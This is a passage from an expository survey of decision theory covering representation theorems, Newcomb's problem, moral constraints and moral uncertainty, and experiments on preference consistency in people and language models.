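| **Main difficulty** | few real choices come with known probabilities | impossible acts, and outcomes whose value varies with the state | one ranking can fit conflicting beliefs, unless the theorist adds beliefs or conditionals |

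## What the theorems justify and what makes an option choice-worthy

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker all have the same form. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign numbers so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This gives us a way to describe her preferences, but it doesn't follow that the hiker has, or should have, degrees of belief and strengths of desire that match the numbers.

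Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still assigns Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

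A functionalist would say that this can't happen, because a desire that never inclines Holmes towards what he wants is hardly a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds to the theorem a claim about how beliefs and desires relate to preferences. The claim is plausible if it means only that people's desires usually affect what they prefer, but such a loose connection wouldn't guarantee that the theorem's exact numbers are Holmes's own.

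### Zynda's other description

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda shows in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

His example uses a belief function b that runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1:

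b(s) = 9 · P(s) + 1

If the hiker's probabilities are 0.6 for fair weather and 0.4 for a storm, b gives them 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, although "fair or stormy" is certain and so has a b of only 10. The rule for valuing an act changes too. For each state, we multiply the outcome's utility by b and then subtract the utility once:

V(f) = [b(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) − u(f(s₁))] + … + [b(sₙ) · u(f(sₙ)) − u(f(sₙ))]

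With utilities of 10 for the view, 7 for the walk and 0 for the soaking, the two descriptions give:

| | Expected utility | V |
|---|---|---|
| **Ridge** | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | (64 − 10) + (0 − 0) = 54 |
| **Valley** | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7 | (44.8 − 7) + (32.2 − 7) = 63 |

V is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks acts in the same order. We therefore can't tell from the hiker's preferences whether she maximises expected utility with probabilities or V with b.

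One reply is that b is just probability on another scale, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius are two scales for temperature. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two such representations are different ways of saying the same thing. The reply seems right about Zynda's example, because b has its own version of the addition rule. For incompatible propositions p and q, b(p or q) = b(p) + b(q) − 1. Beliefs that follow this rule also follow the ordinary one after a change of scale. But the reply assumes that we know what the numbers measure, which we can't learn from preferences alone.

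According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concludes that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits her preferences. On this view, the hiker really does think fair weather more likely than a storm, but the size of the difference depends on which numbers we choose to represent the hiker's beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of such differences matters. People bet without hesitation on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on a politician being an alien, but they would have to think about which of two politicians was more likely to be one. We also say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

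Zynda can reply with Savage's method of comparing events with equally likely series of coin tosses. The method uses only comparisons, yet it can show that the hiker thinks a storm four times as likely as snow. But it works only for someone who has opinions about a great many events, and most people probably don't.

### From a description to a requirement

The theorems are also used to argue that people ought to maximise expected utility. The argument is that our preferences ought to meet the theorems' conditions, and that anyone whose preferences meet them can be represented as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this shows only that we ought to be *representable* in that way. In their example, Jones would maximise his expected utility by drinking a glass of good whisky, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. As long as his preferences match those of an imaginary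 puritan who maximises expected utility, Jones can be represented as maximising it too, so he meets every requirement the argument supports.

One could close the gap by adding the premise that any such representation of a person's preferences describes what she really believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this premise is a claim about psychology, nobody has evidence for it, because no one has studied people whose preferences meet all the conditions. If it is true by definition, the requirement becomes empty, because it applies only to people who have beliefs and utilities in the defined sense, and they already maximise expected utility.

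The philosopher David Christensen replaced the premise with a requirement. Someone who is more confident of a storm than of snow should prefer winning a prize if there is a storm to winning the same prize if there is snow. Christensen hoped to show that only probabilities could satisfy this when a person's preferences meet the conditions. But any set of numbers in the same order satisfies it too. Meacham and Weisberg give the function

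f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

which turns 0.6 into 0.5, and 0.4 into about −0.33. A hiker with these degrees of belief would still prefer to bet on fair weather. Christensen's requirement does establish something about the order of her beliefs, for instance that if she thinks a storm more likely than snow, she should also think "storm or sun" more likely than "snow or sun". Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is more obvious than the conditions on preference used to derive it, so the derivation gives nobody a new reason to accept it.

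Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that preferences aren't necessary for belief. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all options but can still look at the clouds and think rain more likely than snow. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to him, because its fifth condition requires at least one strict preference. A defender of the preference-based view of belief could appeal to the bets the monk would make if he began to care about a prize. But the monk would presumably bet on rain because he already thinks it more likely, and gaining desires might change his opinions as well. Eriksson and Hájek suggested treating degree of belief as a basic concept, which we understand through its connections with evidence, feeling and action.

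These objections do little to weaken a more modest use of the theorems, which is to measure beliefs and desires. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) separates this problem of measurement from the problem of justifying claims about rational belief and desire. If we already have reason to think that the hiker maximises expected utility, Savage's theorem explains how we can infer from her choices between bets how probable she thinks a storm is. Similarly, when we measure temperature with a thermometer, we rely on a theory of how mercury expands and don't expect the thermometer to prove it.

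### Preferences first or values first

How serious the gap is depends on what one takes utilities to be. On the constructive reading, an agent's preferences define her utilities. Some who accept this reading regard utilities as only a convenient summary of preferences, while functionalists consider them real states defined partly by their role in preference. On the realist reading, the strengths of an agent's desires and beliefs do not depend on her preferences. These strengths determine how choice-worthy each option is, and her preferences should rank the options accordingly.

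Buchak points out that "maximise expected utility" means different things to realists and constructivists. A realist can take it to mean "given the utilities you have, prefer the option with the highest expectation", while a constructivist has to take it to mean "have preferences that fit some utility function". Suppose the hiker reports utilities and probabilities that favour the valley, but prefers the ridge. A realist who believes her report will say she has made a mistake. A constructivist will conclude that those aren't her utilities, unless her preference for the ridge conflicts with her other preferences.

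The difference matters most when someone wants advice before she has a preference. Suppose the hiker has never compared the two walks. On the realist reading, her probabilities and utilities give the ridge an expected utility of 6 and the valley 7, so she should prefer the valley. A constructivist can reach the same answer if the hiker has enough other preferences. Her choices between lotteries and bets may already imply that she is indifferent between the valley walk and a 0.7 chance of the view, and that she gives a storm a probability of 0.4. The ridge is then equivalent to a 0.6 chance of the view, so only a preference for the valley is consistent with her other preferences.

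She could also prefer the ridge and change her mind about the 0.7 lottery. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, asks why the preferences someone already has should govern the missing ones, rather than the other way round. A fair answer here is that she may be surer of her judgement about the lottery than of any new judgement about the ridge. But a beginner with almost no preferences about walks would get no help, because whatever she chose would maximise expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

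The realist also faces two problems. First, people often can't tell by introspection how strongly they desire something, and the usual way of finding out, asking for their preferences between lotteries, assumes that they maximise expected utility. Second, the realist needs a reason to rank options by their expected utility. Buchak notes that if a hiker knew which walk would give her what she most wanted, preferring the means that serve her ends would simply be preferring that walk. When she doesn't know, it is an open question what this requires, and maximising expected utility is one possible answer.

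Perhaps this is why Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reaches the initially surprising conclusion that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but normative decision theory needs the behaviouristic one, on which probabilities and utilities merely represent preferences. This constructive reading gives poor advice to beginners, but it replaces the demand to maximise an average with conditions such as transitivity and independence, which people can examine one at a time. A realist who wants to use the same conditions has to explain why satisfying them means being guided by one's actual desires.

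### Expected utility without a representation theorem

An older defence of averaging is that, over many independent choices, the total utility someone gets will very probably be close to the total she expected. Easwaran rejects this defence because a good series of choices can include bad ones, and because no finite series makes the result certain. He also considers the principle that one should prefer whatever will very probably turn out better. Under this principle, one should accept a gamble that would almost certainly bring a small gain but has a tiny chance of catastrophe, even when its expected utility is terrible.

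Easwaran begins with probabilities and values and derives the preferences a person ought to have. He starts from a weak form of dominance, which says that an agent should prefer one act to another if it gives a better outcome in every state. He then adds the indifference principles that exchanging outcomes between equally likely states makes no difference, and that a gain in some states cancels a loss of the same size in equally likely states. If the agent should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C.

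We can divide Saturday's weather into ten equally likely states, six fair and four stormy. Each trade below lowers utility by 2 units in each of four fair states and raises it by 2 in each of the four stormy ones.

| | Fair states 1–2 | Fair states 3–4 | Fair states 5–6 | Four stormy states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ridge** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **After one trade** | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| **After two trades** | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
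| **After three trades** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Valley** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The hiker should be indifferent to each trade, so the ridge is as good as an act worth 6 in every state. The valley is better than that act in every state, so she should prefer the valley to the ridge.

Nobody could perform the acts in the middle rows, and the hiker has probably never thought about anything like them. Savage's theory would require her to rank them, but Easwaran's requires only that certain preferences between them would be correct if she considered them. His theory can therefore be used to advise her before she has any preference about either walk. Easwaran also proves that his principles never require her both to strictly prefer A to B and to be indifferent between them, whereas representation theorems assume consistent preferences.

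The argument depends mostly on the principle about trades, and a cautious person will object to it. Bob, who values each dollar equally but doesn't like to risk ending up with nothing, would not accept that 2 units lost in fair weather cancel 2 gained in a storm. He would say that the gain matters more because it raises the worst result. Easwaran suggests that his theory could be modified to allow for attitudes like Bob's.

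The derivation also assumes that the difference between 0 and 2 units is the same size as the difference between 8 and 10. Pareto and the ordinalists denied that anyone could establish this by looking at choices. So Easwaran gives a good answer to why a realist should average, but only for someone who already accepts that strengths of desire come in comparable amounts.

### Newcomb's problem

Even a realist who knows all the numbers has to decide which probabilities to use. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the standard test case in 1969. Someone is offered two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he predicted she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. Suppose he is right 99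 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and she values each dollar equally.

| | Closed box holds $1 million | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Jeffrey's theory weights each result by its probability given the act:

Closed box: 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000

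This is evidential decision theory, and it favours the closed box by a large margin. Causal decision theorists reply that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and her choice can't change that. They use the probability that each result would follow if she acted, keeping the past fixed. If q is her probability that the closed box contains the million, then

Closed box: q · $1,000,000

Both boxes: q · $1,000,000 + $1,000

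Whatever q is, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

On both theories, learning that she will take only the closed box would be excellent news, because it would mean that she is almost certainly about to become rich. Both sides therefore agree that taking only the closed box is more desirable, but causal theorists deny that this makes it more choice-worthy. A person can prefer one proposition as news and another as something to do, and the word "prefers" covers both.

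Those who take one box point out that they usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. This answer seems correct if we are judging the choice itself, since anyone who took one box and found the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. But it is better to be the kind of person who takes one box, and according to both theories, anyone who could become that kind of person before the prediction should do so.

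The dispute also affects more realistic choices. By Jeffrey's formula, the smoker should quit, because a long life is more likely if she does. Suppose she learns that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both early death and a tendency to smoke. If the probabilities given each act stay the same, she should still quit by Jeffrey's formula, but by the causal formula she should smoke, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Ellery Eells defended evidential theory in the 1980s by arguing that such a gene would work through her desires, so once she notices how much she wants a cigarette, smoking it gives her no further evidence about her genes. This argument works fairly well for the smoker, but it is less convincing in cases involving a predictor whose methods are unknown.

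Representation theorems don't settle whether evidential or causal decision theory is correct, because Joyce's theorem covers both. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box and someone who takes both boxes can each have consistent preferences.

### Forbidden and optional acts

Morality raises a further doubt about whether a person should choose the option she ranks highest. Suppose a guide has promised to lead a party, but if she breaks her promise, she can persuade two other guides to keep theirs. Many people think she should keep her promise, even though one broken promise seems less bad than two. Philosophers call a moral rule a constraint if it forbids an act even when the act would prevent more acts of the same kind.

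Nozick treated constraints as limits on what one may choose. On this view, the guide removes the forbidden options and then picks the best of the rest, so she may have to reject the option whose result she considers most desirable. Other philosophers build the constraint into the outcomes, which they call consequentialising. The guide distinguishes "I break my promise" from "other guides break theirs" and ranks the first lower. She can then choose the option at the top of her ranking and still obey the constraint. Each guide needs her own ranking because each gives special weight to her own promises.

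This is the method that split Maurice's day at home into two outcomes, and it is open to the same objection. If we may put any feature of an act into its outcome, we can describe almost any moral code as a rule to choose the best outcome. That description may also get the explanation backwards, since the guide presumably ranks breaking her promise low because she already thinks it wrong.

Constraints are harder to apply under uncertainty, because they have to cover acts that only might break them. A total ban on risking an innocent person's life would forbid driving to work. One could instead forbid only acts with more than, say, a 5 per cent risk of killing someone. But a rescuer might have the chance to carry out two rescues, each with an independent 4 per cent risk of killing a bystander. The rule permits either rescue, yet if she does both, the risk that at least one bystander dies is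 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, which is over the limit. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind for absolute moral rules in 2006. Giving a death a large but finite negative utility avoids the problem, because the expected losses of the two rescues add up. However, a large enough benefit will then justify killing, so the constraint is no longer absolute.

Ordinary morality also leaves some very good acts optional. In an example from the philosopher Joe Horton, someone can save two children from a collapsing building, but only by letting it crush her arms. She could also do nothing, or save just one child and suffer the same injury. Most people think that she may either do nothing or save both, but that saving only one would be wrong.

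No complete ranking gives these verdicts if she may choose only a top-ranked option. Doing nothing and saving both would have to tie for first place, with saving one below them. If saving both became impossible, she would then be forbidden to save one child, which is absurd. Douglas Portmore's theory uses two rankings, one by moral reasons alone and another by all her reasons, and counts an act as wrong only if some alternative is better on both. Saving both is better than saving one on both rankings. Doing nothing is worst by moral reasons, but it need not be worse than either rescue by all her reasons, because she would lose her arms in a rescue. A single ranking gives the same verdicts if it has a preferential gap between doing nothing and each rescue, and she may take any option that she doesn't rank below another.

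Whether people must choose what they most prefer depends partly on what the preference takes into account. If a preference is a judgement of overall choice-worthiness, an agent who chooses a lower-ranked option acts against her own view of what she has most reason to do. If it ranks options only by how desirable their results would be, she may have good reason to choose a lower-ranked one.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

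A person may also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that she should treat this much like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory assigns every option a degree of choice-worthiness. For each option, she multiplies these degrees by her credences (degrees of belief) in the theories and adds the results. She then prefers the option with the highest total.

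Suppose a diner can order beef stew (A) or bean stew (B). She has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which animals don't matter morally and 0.2 in one on which they matter a great deal.

| | Animals don't matter (0.8) | Animals matter (0.2) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, beef** | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| **B, beans** | 8 | 0 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 |

She should order the beans, even though she thinks the beef is probably the better choice. If she followed the theory she found most likely, she would order the beef and ignore how much more is at stake on the other theory. But counting the stakes lets an improbable theory determine the choice. If her credence in the second theory were only 0.001 and it gave the beef −20,000, the beef would still score lower, at about −10 compared with 8 for the beans.

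The numbers are harder to justify than the rule. A moral theory that also ranks lotteries might fix its own interval scale using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, but the unit would be arbitrary. Dividing the second theory's scores by 10 doesn't change what the theory implies about beef and beans, but it changes the totals to 7.6 for the beef and 6.4 for the beans. Comparing the hiker's utilities with her brother's raises the same difficulty. Some moral theories only rank options, without giving a scale.

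One solution is to look for judgements that the theories share. If both include the same judgement about how much worse it is to break a serious promise than to keep it, that difference can serve as a common unit. But the theories may share several judgements, and these may imply different exchange rates. Another method is to rescale the theories' scores so that they have the same spread. If we consider only the two stews, the one each theory ranks higher then scores one unit more than the other, and the beef wins by 0.8 to 0.2. Adding other dishes could change the result, so someone has to decide which options to include.

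MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the idea that moral theories can place options on a common scale of choice-worthiness. This realist answer makes sense of the thought that much more is at stake if animals matter, but it doesn't give the diner a way to find out how much more.

Stefan Riedener has developed a constructive alternative that uses a representation theorem to derive the comparison between theories from preferences under moral uncertainty. If the diner would be indifferent between the stews at a credence of 10/11 in the first theory, then the 20-point difference between them on the second theory is worth ten times the 2-point difference on the first. But someone who wants to use a theory to decide how cautious to be about eating animals is unlikely to know at what credence she would be indifferent.

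## Whether people and language models have such preferences

Any theory that derives numbers from preferences needs evidence of what those preferences are. Researchers mostly collect this evidence in four ways, and each relies on assumptions.

| Method | What the person does | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated pairwise choice** | picks one of two options, often many times | her ranking stays the same between questions, or varies in a regular way |
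| **Pricing** | names the lowest price at which she would sell an option | she weighs its features in the same way when she thinks about money |
| **Budget choice** | divides a sum between goods at changing prices | she understands the prices, and her tastes do not change |
| **Stated ranking** | puts a list of options in order | she knows her ranking and reports it honestly |

The format can also impose some of the conditions that researchers want to test. Someone who has to pick one of two options cannot report a preferential gap, and someone who ranks options in a numbered list or gives each one a price cannot report a cycle.

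### Cycles and changes of mind

Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles. He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. At each step the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance rose by 1 in 24. He showed the chances on wheels, and neighbouring wheels looked almost the same. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, because they would notice the difference. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and had each of them choose between the gambles in all ten pairs, 20 times per pair.

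Students often gave different answers when offered the same pair of gambles again, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By this measure he found cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majorities can form a cycle even if every choice comes from a transitive ranking. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever venue is closer to that day's classroom.

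| | Closest | Middle | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| **Wednesday** | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| **Friday** | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

Two thirds of the time she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Her ranking changes from day to day but never contains a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. For five options or fewer, this is possible exactly when every three options satisfy

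P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, fails with a score of 1.1. His majority choices look transitive, but a person who ranks A above B on 90 per cent of days and B above C on 90 per cent of days must rank A above C on at least 80 per cent of days.

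Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and found that six of his eight students broke the condition, but only one by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. One student broke the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. With 54 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, one would expect two or three such results by chance.

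This undermines the best-known evidence for cyclic preferences, but passing the test is weak evidence of having a ranking. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer also passes. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses against her preference one time in three, passes too, because her choices have the same frequencies as the professor's. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture including cycles might also fit their data, but favor transitive rankings because they are simpler.

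### The same bets, chosen and priced

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

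In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the result did not matter for economics. They suspected, among other things, that people had no reason to answer carefully, so they paid one group according to its answers. To encourage honest prices, they drew an offer at random and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as the seller's price. A seller who names too high a price may miss an offer she would have liked, and one who names too low a price may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to her. Reversals were more common in the paid group. When people chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 70 per cent of the time in the paid group, compared with 56 per cent in the unpaid group.

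A preference reversal looks like a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If those prices are right, she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by also having people choose between each bet and a sure sum between the two prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles. In about two thirds, people took the sure sum over the long shot, so they had priced the long shot too high. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar prizes.

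This result is a bigger problem for the theory of preference than Tversky's cycles were. An economist who saw only the person's choices could fit a utility function to them, and one who saw only her prices could fit another. Each function would describe her consistently, but the two would rank the bets in opposite orders.

### Dividing a budget

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) applied revealed preference theory to 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a budget line at random and the person divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, knowing that only one would pay out. The paper scored consistency with an index based on Afriat's work, which measures how far a person's budgets would have to shrink to remove every conflict between her choices. Perfect consistency scores 1, and the buyer of bread and cheese who spent 5 each time,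 when the other bundle cost 4, would score 4/5, or 0.8.

The average score was about 0.88, so most people were not fully consistent, though many came close. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after the researchers allowed for several other differences between households. Choi and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of good decision-making, and the link with wealth gives this some support. But a person can score highly without thinking much about the options. Someone who always puts the same number of tokens in each account gets a perfect score, because her choices maximise the smaller of the two amounts. She may care only about the worst result, or she may have found a rule that saves her from comparing the options. On Guala's view she has a preference either way, since she is disposed to choose as the function describes. For a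 judgementalist, whether she has one depends on whether she ever judged an equal split to be better.

### How often people make Allais's choices

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between L₁ and L₂ and between L₃ and L₄, with imaginary prizes. In the first choice 82 per cent chose L₂, the certain 2,400, and in the second 83 per cent chose L₃. At least 61 per cent chose both L₂ and L₃, which violates independence. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko later reviewed 81 experiments of this kind and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It is most likely when the prizes are large and imaginary, and some designs produce the opposite pattern.

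It is also unclear whether a related problem of Allais's shows that people's preferences violate independence. People choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so independence requires the same preference in both. But the difference in expected utility also falls to a quarter, which makes people more likely to choose the option they like less by mistake. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the $3,000, and 80 per cent choose it in the first problem. On a standard model of such mistakes, about 58 per cent will choose the corresponding option in the second. If mistakes in the two problems are statistically independent, 33 per cent of people will switch from the safer option to the riskier one and only 12 per cent will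 switch the other way, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

Slips of this kind cannot explain everything, because they would never lead a majority to take the riskier option in the second problem, as 65 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. In a 2024 study of 900 people, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of slips by asking for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic preference of Allais's kind. Valuations have faults of their own, as the reversals showed, so this does not prove that people satisfy independence. But it does mean that counting Allais-type choices is a poor way to estimate how many people have Allais's preferences.

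### Asking the same question again

If slips or changing tastes explained why people's answers vary, people would answer consistently when asked the same question several times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students, who chose between lotteries that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one question, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. The students first answered each question three times with other questions in between, and 90 per cent changed their answer at least once. Later they answered questions three times in a row, after the researchers had told them about the repetition, and 71 per cent still changed their answer at least once.

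Almost all the switching happened in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. The difference between the lotteries' expected values predicted switching poorly, so nearly equal values do not fully explain it. For some questions, the students could also pay a token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 per cent did so at least once. No one who maximises expected utility would pay, because a coin toss between two lotteries has the average of their expected utilities, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. Most students who switched within a row said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, often to spread their risk.

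A person can want to mix options if she has several utility functions and judges each option by its lowest score. By this rule, the hiker's coin toss between skiing and the beach beats either holiday, because its lowest score is 2 and theirs is 1. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model of this type, which also predicts their finding that students who switched more were more likely to make Allais's choices. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out tastes that change from one moment to the next. But it is hard to explain the choice of a coin toss by changing tastes, because someone with a definite taste at the moment of choosing has no reason to toss a coin.

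If this is right, a person who chooses A today and B tomorrow may be acting on a ranking that includes mixtures of the two, rather than failing to act on a ranking of A and B. In that case, a researcher who records only which option she took will mistake her policy for noise.

### Correcting one's own choices

Savage withdrew his first answer to Allais's problem after thinking about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave students a similar chance to reconsider, using six rules that included transitivity and independence. Students first decided whether to let each rule choose for them. A student who accepted transitivity, and chose A over B and B over C, would receive A in a choice between A and C. Students accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. They accepted reversed rules, such as one that would give that student C, only about 10 per cent of the time,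 so they were not agreeing to everything. Sixty per cent of the students accepted all six original rules.

The students then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers showed students that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the students changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who chose between imaginary retirement investments. Their reconsidered choices fitted almost all the axioms better than their original choices did.

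Revisions like these are evidence that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but weaker evidence that a consistent ranking existed beforehand. A student may work out her ranking only when she sees the conflict, or may follow the rule because the experiment has drawn her attention to it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods as involving "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'". The students who left the conflict alone are also hard to interpret, because they may not have cared enough to fix it, or may have wanted both the rule and the choices that broke it.

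### Looking for preferential gaps

Researchers can look for gaps with a version of the small-improvement argument. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists in which one option stayed the same while the other gradually improved, and let them randomise between the two on any row. Indifference would give a person reason to randomise on at most one row of a list. Most people randomised in most lists, and over very large ranges.

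This rules out simple indifference, but a cautious person who has a complete ranking and likes mixtures would behave the same way. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations and found that random variation in choice accounts for most mixing and incomplete preferences for a small share.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say directly that they could not rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their answers. About 40 per cent said so at least once, though not often. Participants became less consistent when they had to choose, and Nielsen and Rigotti estimate that up to 98 per cent of people reveal some incompleteness indirectly. The result therefore depends heavily on the measure. People may not notice that they lack a preference, or may give an answer because having none feels like a failure.

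### Error around a ranking, or a ranking made on the spot

Economists have often assumed that people already have a ranking and treated inconsistent answers as errors. Plott suggested that people discover their preferences through practice, so early answers are unreliable and later ones improve. Slovic and Lichtenstein argued instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind.

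The two views predict different kinds of inconsistency. If the inconsistencies are errors, they should favour each bet about equally often, apart from differences in how easy the bets are to compare. But people favour the long shot more when they name prices than when they choose, even when real money is at stake. Practice probably doesn't stop the switching either, since most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students still switched in the later part of the experiment.

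People can also give orderly answers when they construct their preferences as they answer. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy goods such as wine and chocolates at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered more, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. Later researchers have found smaller effects of arbitrary numbers. If the effect is even partly real, a person can rank goods sensibly without having a settled amount she would pay for any of them.

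Neither view seems right about all preferences. Hardly any student switched when one lottery was clearly better, so people do not make up every answer on the spot. People most plausibly construct their preferences in hard comparisons, where an option is better in one respect and worse in another. A theorist also learns most about someone's utility scale from these comparisons, since everybody prefers more money to less. Bradley could accept that the hiker forms her judgement only when she has to choose, because it would still be a judgement, but an economist who uses it to predict her next choice needs it to last.

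### Fitting a ranking to a language model

Researchers have begun to use the same methods on language models, programs that generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and fitted the answers with a random-utility model. In this type of model, an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

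P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The procedure always produces a ranking by μ, even from incoherent answers, so the evidence for a preference is how well the ranking predicts comparisons that the researchers left out.

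The fit was better for larger language models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Translating the questions, rewording them or changing the labels made little difference to the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested in this way. The models studied included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the figures are out of date, but the difficulties of interpretation remain.

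A list that runs from a kayak to a devastating asteroid contains many easy comparisons, and people rarely contradict themselves on those either. The models also sometimes answered "A" whichever option came first. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, although it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and counting such answers as ties improved the fit. But an indifferent agent should take the money if the offer rises slightly above $3,000. If a model kept answering "A" over a wide range of amounts, a preferential gap or a bias towards the letter that outweighs a weak preference would describe it better than indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which two labels for the same alternative should each receive half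 the probability, so a model that always answers "A" when it is indifferent would fail.

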